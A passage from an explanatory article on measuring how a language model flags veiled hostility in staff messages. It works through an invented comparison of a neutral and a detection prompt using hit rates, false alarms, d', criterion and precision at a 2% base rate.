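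The questionnaire is too small to use alone. A model that raises no false alarms on the five accidental situations could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 45%. Models may also have seen the questions in training, and the situations describe events, not emails. The questionnaire may be most useful as a pattern for writing more test messages, some with a clear intention and some without.

### A worked comparison

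Suppose a firm wants to find staff messages that contain veiled hostility so that a trained mediator can read them. It expects 2% of messages to be hostile. It collects 100 hostile and 300 harmless messages and runs a neutral prompt and a detection prompt on all of them. All the figures are invented, and d' and c include the small correction given above.

| | Neutral prompt | Detection prompt |
|---|---|---|
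| Hits (of 100) | 62 | 81 |
| Right-reason hits | 58 | 66 |
| False alarms (of 300) | 6 | 33 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.32 | 2.09 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| Precision in the test | 91% | 71% |
| Precision at a 2% base rate | 39% | 13% |

With the detection prompt, the model finds 81 hostile messages, 19 more than with the neutral prompt, but only eight more for the right reason. When the firm removes the barbs and runs the messages again, the model still flags 15 of those 81 with the detection prompt, compared with three of 62 with the neutral prompt.

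The difference in d' could be due to chance with this many messages, so the firm can't conclude that the detection prompt made the model worse at telling the two kinds of message apart. It also has no evidence that the prompt made the model better. The increase in false alarms is much clearer. The model's answers differed between the prompts on 29 harmless messages, and it flagged 28 of those under the detection prompt.

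In 1,000 real messages, a model given the detection prompt would find about four more hostile ones and wrongly flag 88 more harmless ones. That is about 23 extra false reports for each extra hit, so the prompt is worth using only if missing a hostile message is at least 23 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. If hits count only when the model flags the message for the right reason, the figure is 55. Chen and colleagues did a similar calculation for their restaurant checkers. When half of the recommendations were wrong, the extra suspicion caused by a detailed account was worthwhile only if missing an error was about 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation.

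The firm decides that a mediator does less harm by missing a veiled insult than by reading 88 more innocent messages, so it chooses the neutral prompt. It also decides that no report will lead directly to discipline. With six false alarms in 300 messages, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.9% and 4.3%. The neutral prompt's precision would be 58% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher one.

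Of the detection prompt's 33 false alarms, 17 came from treating brevity as hostility, ten from inventing a background, and six from mistaking annoyance about a situation for hostility towards the recipient. The firm could revise the prompt to address these mistakes, but it would need to test the revision on new messages, since a prompt adjusted to fit these 33 would perform better on them than in actual use on the mailbox.
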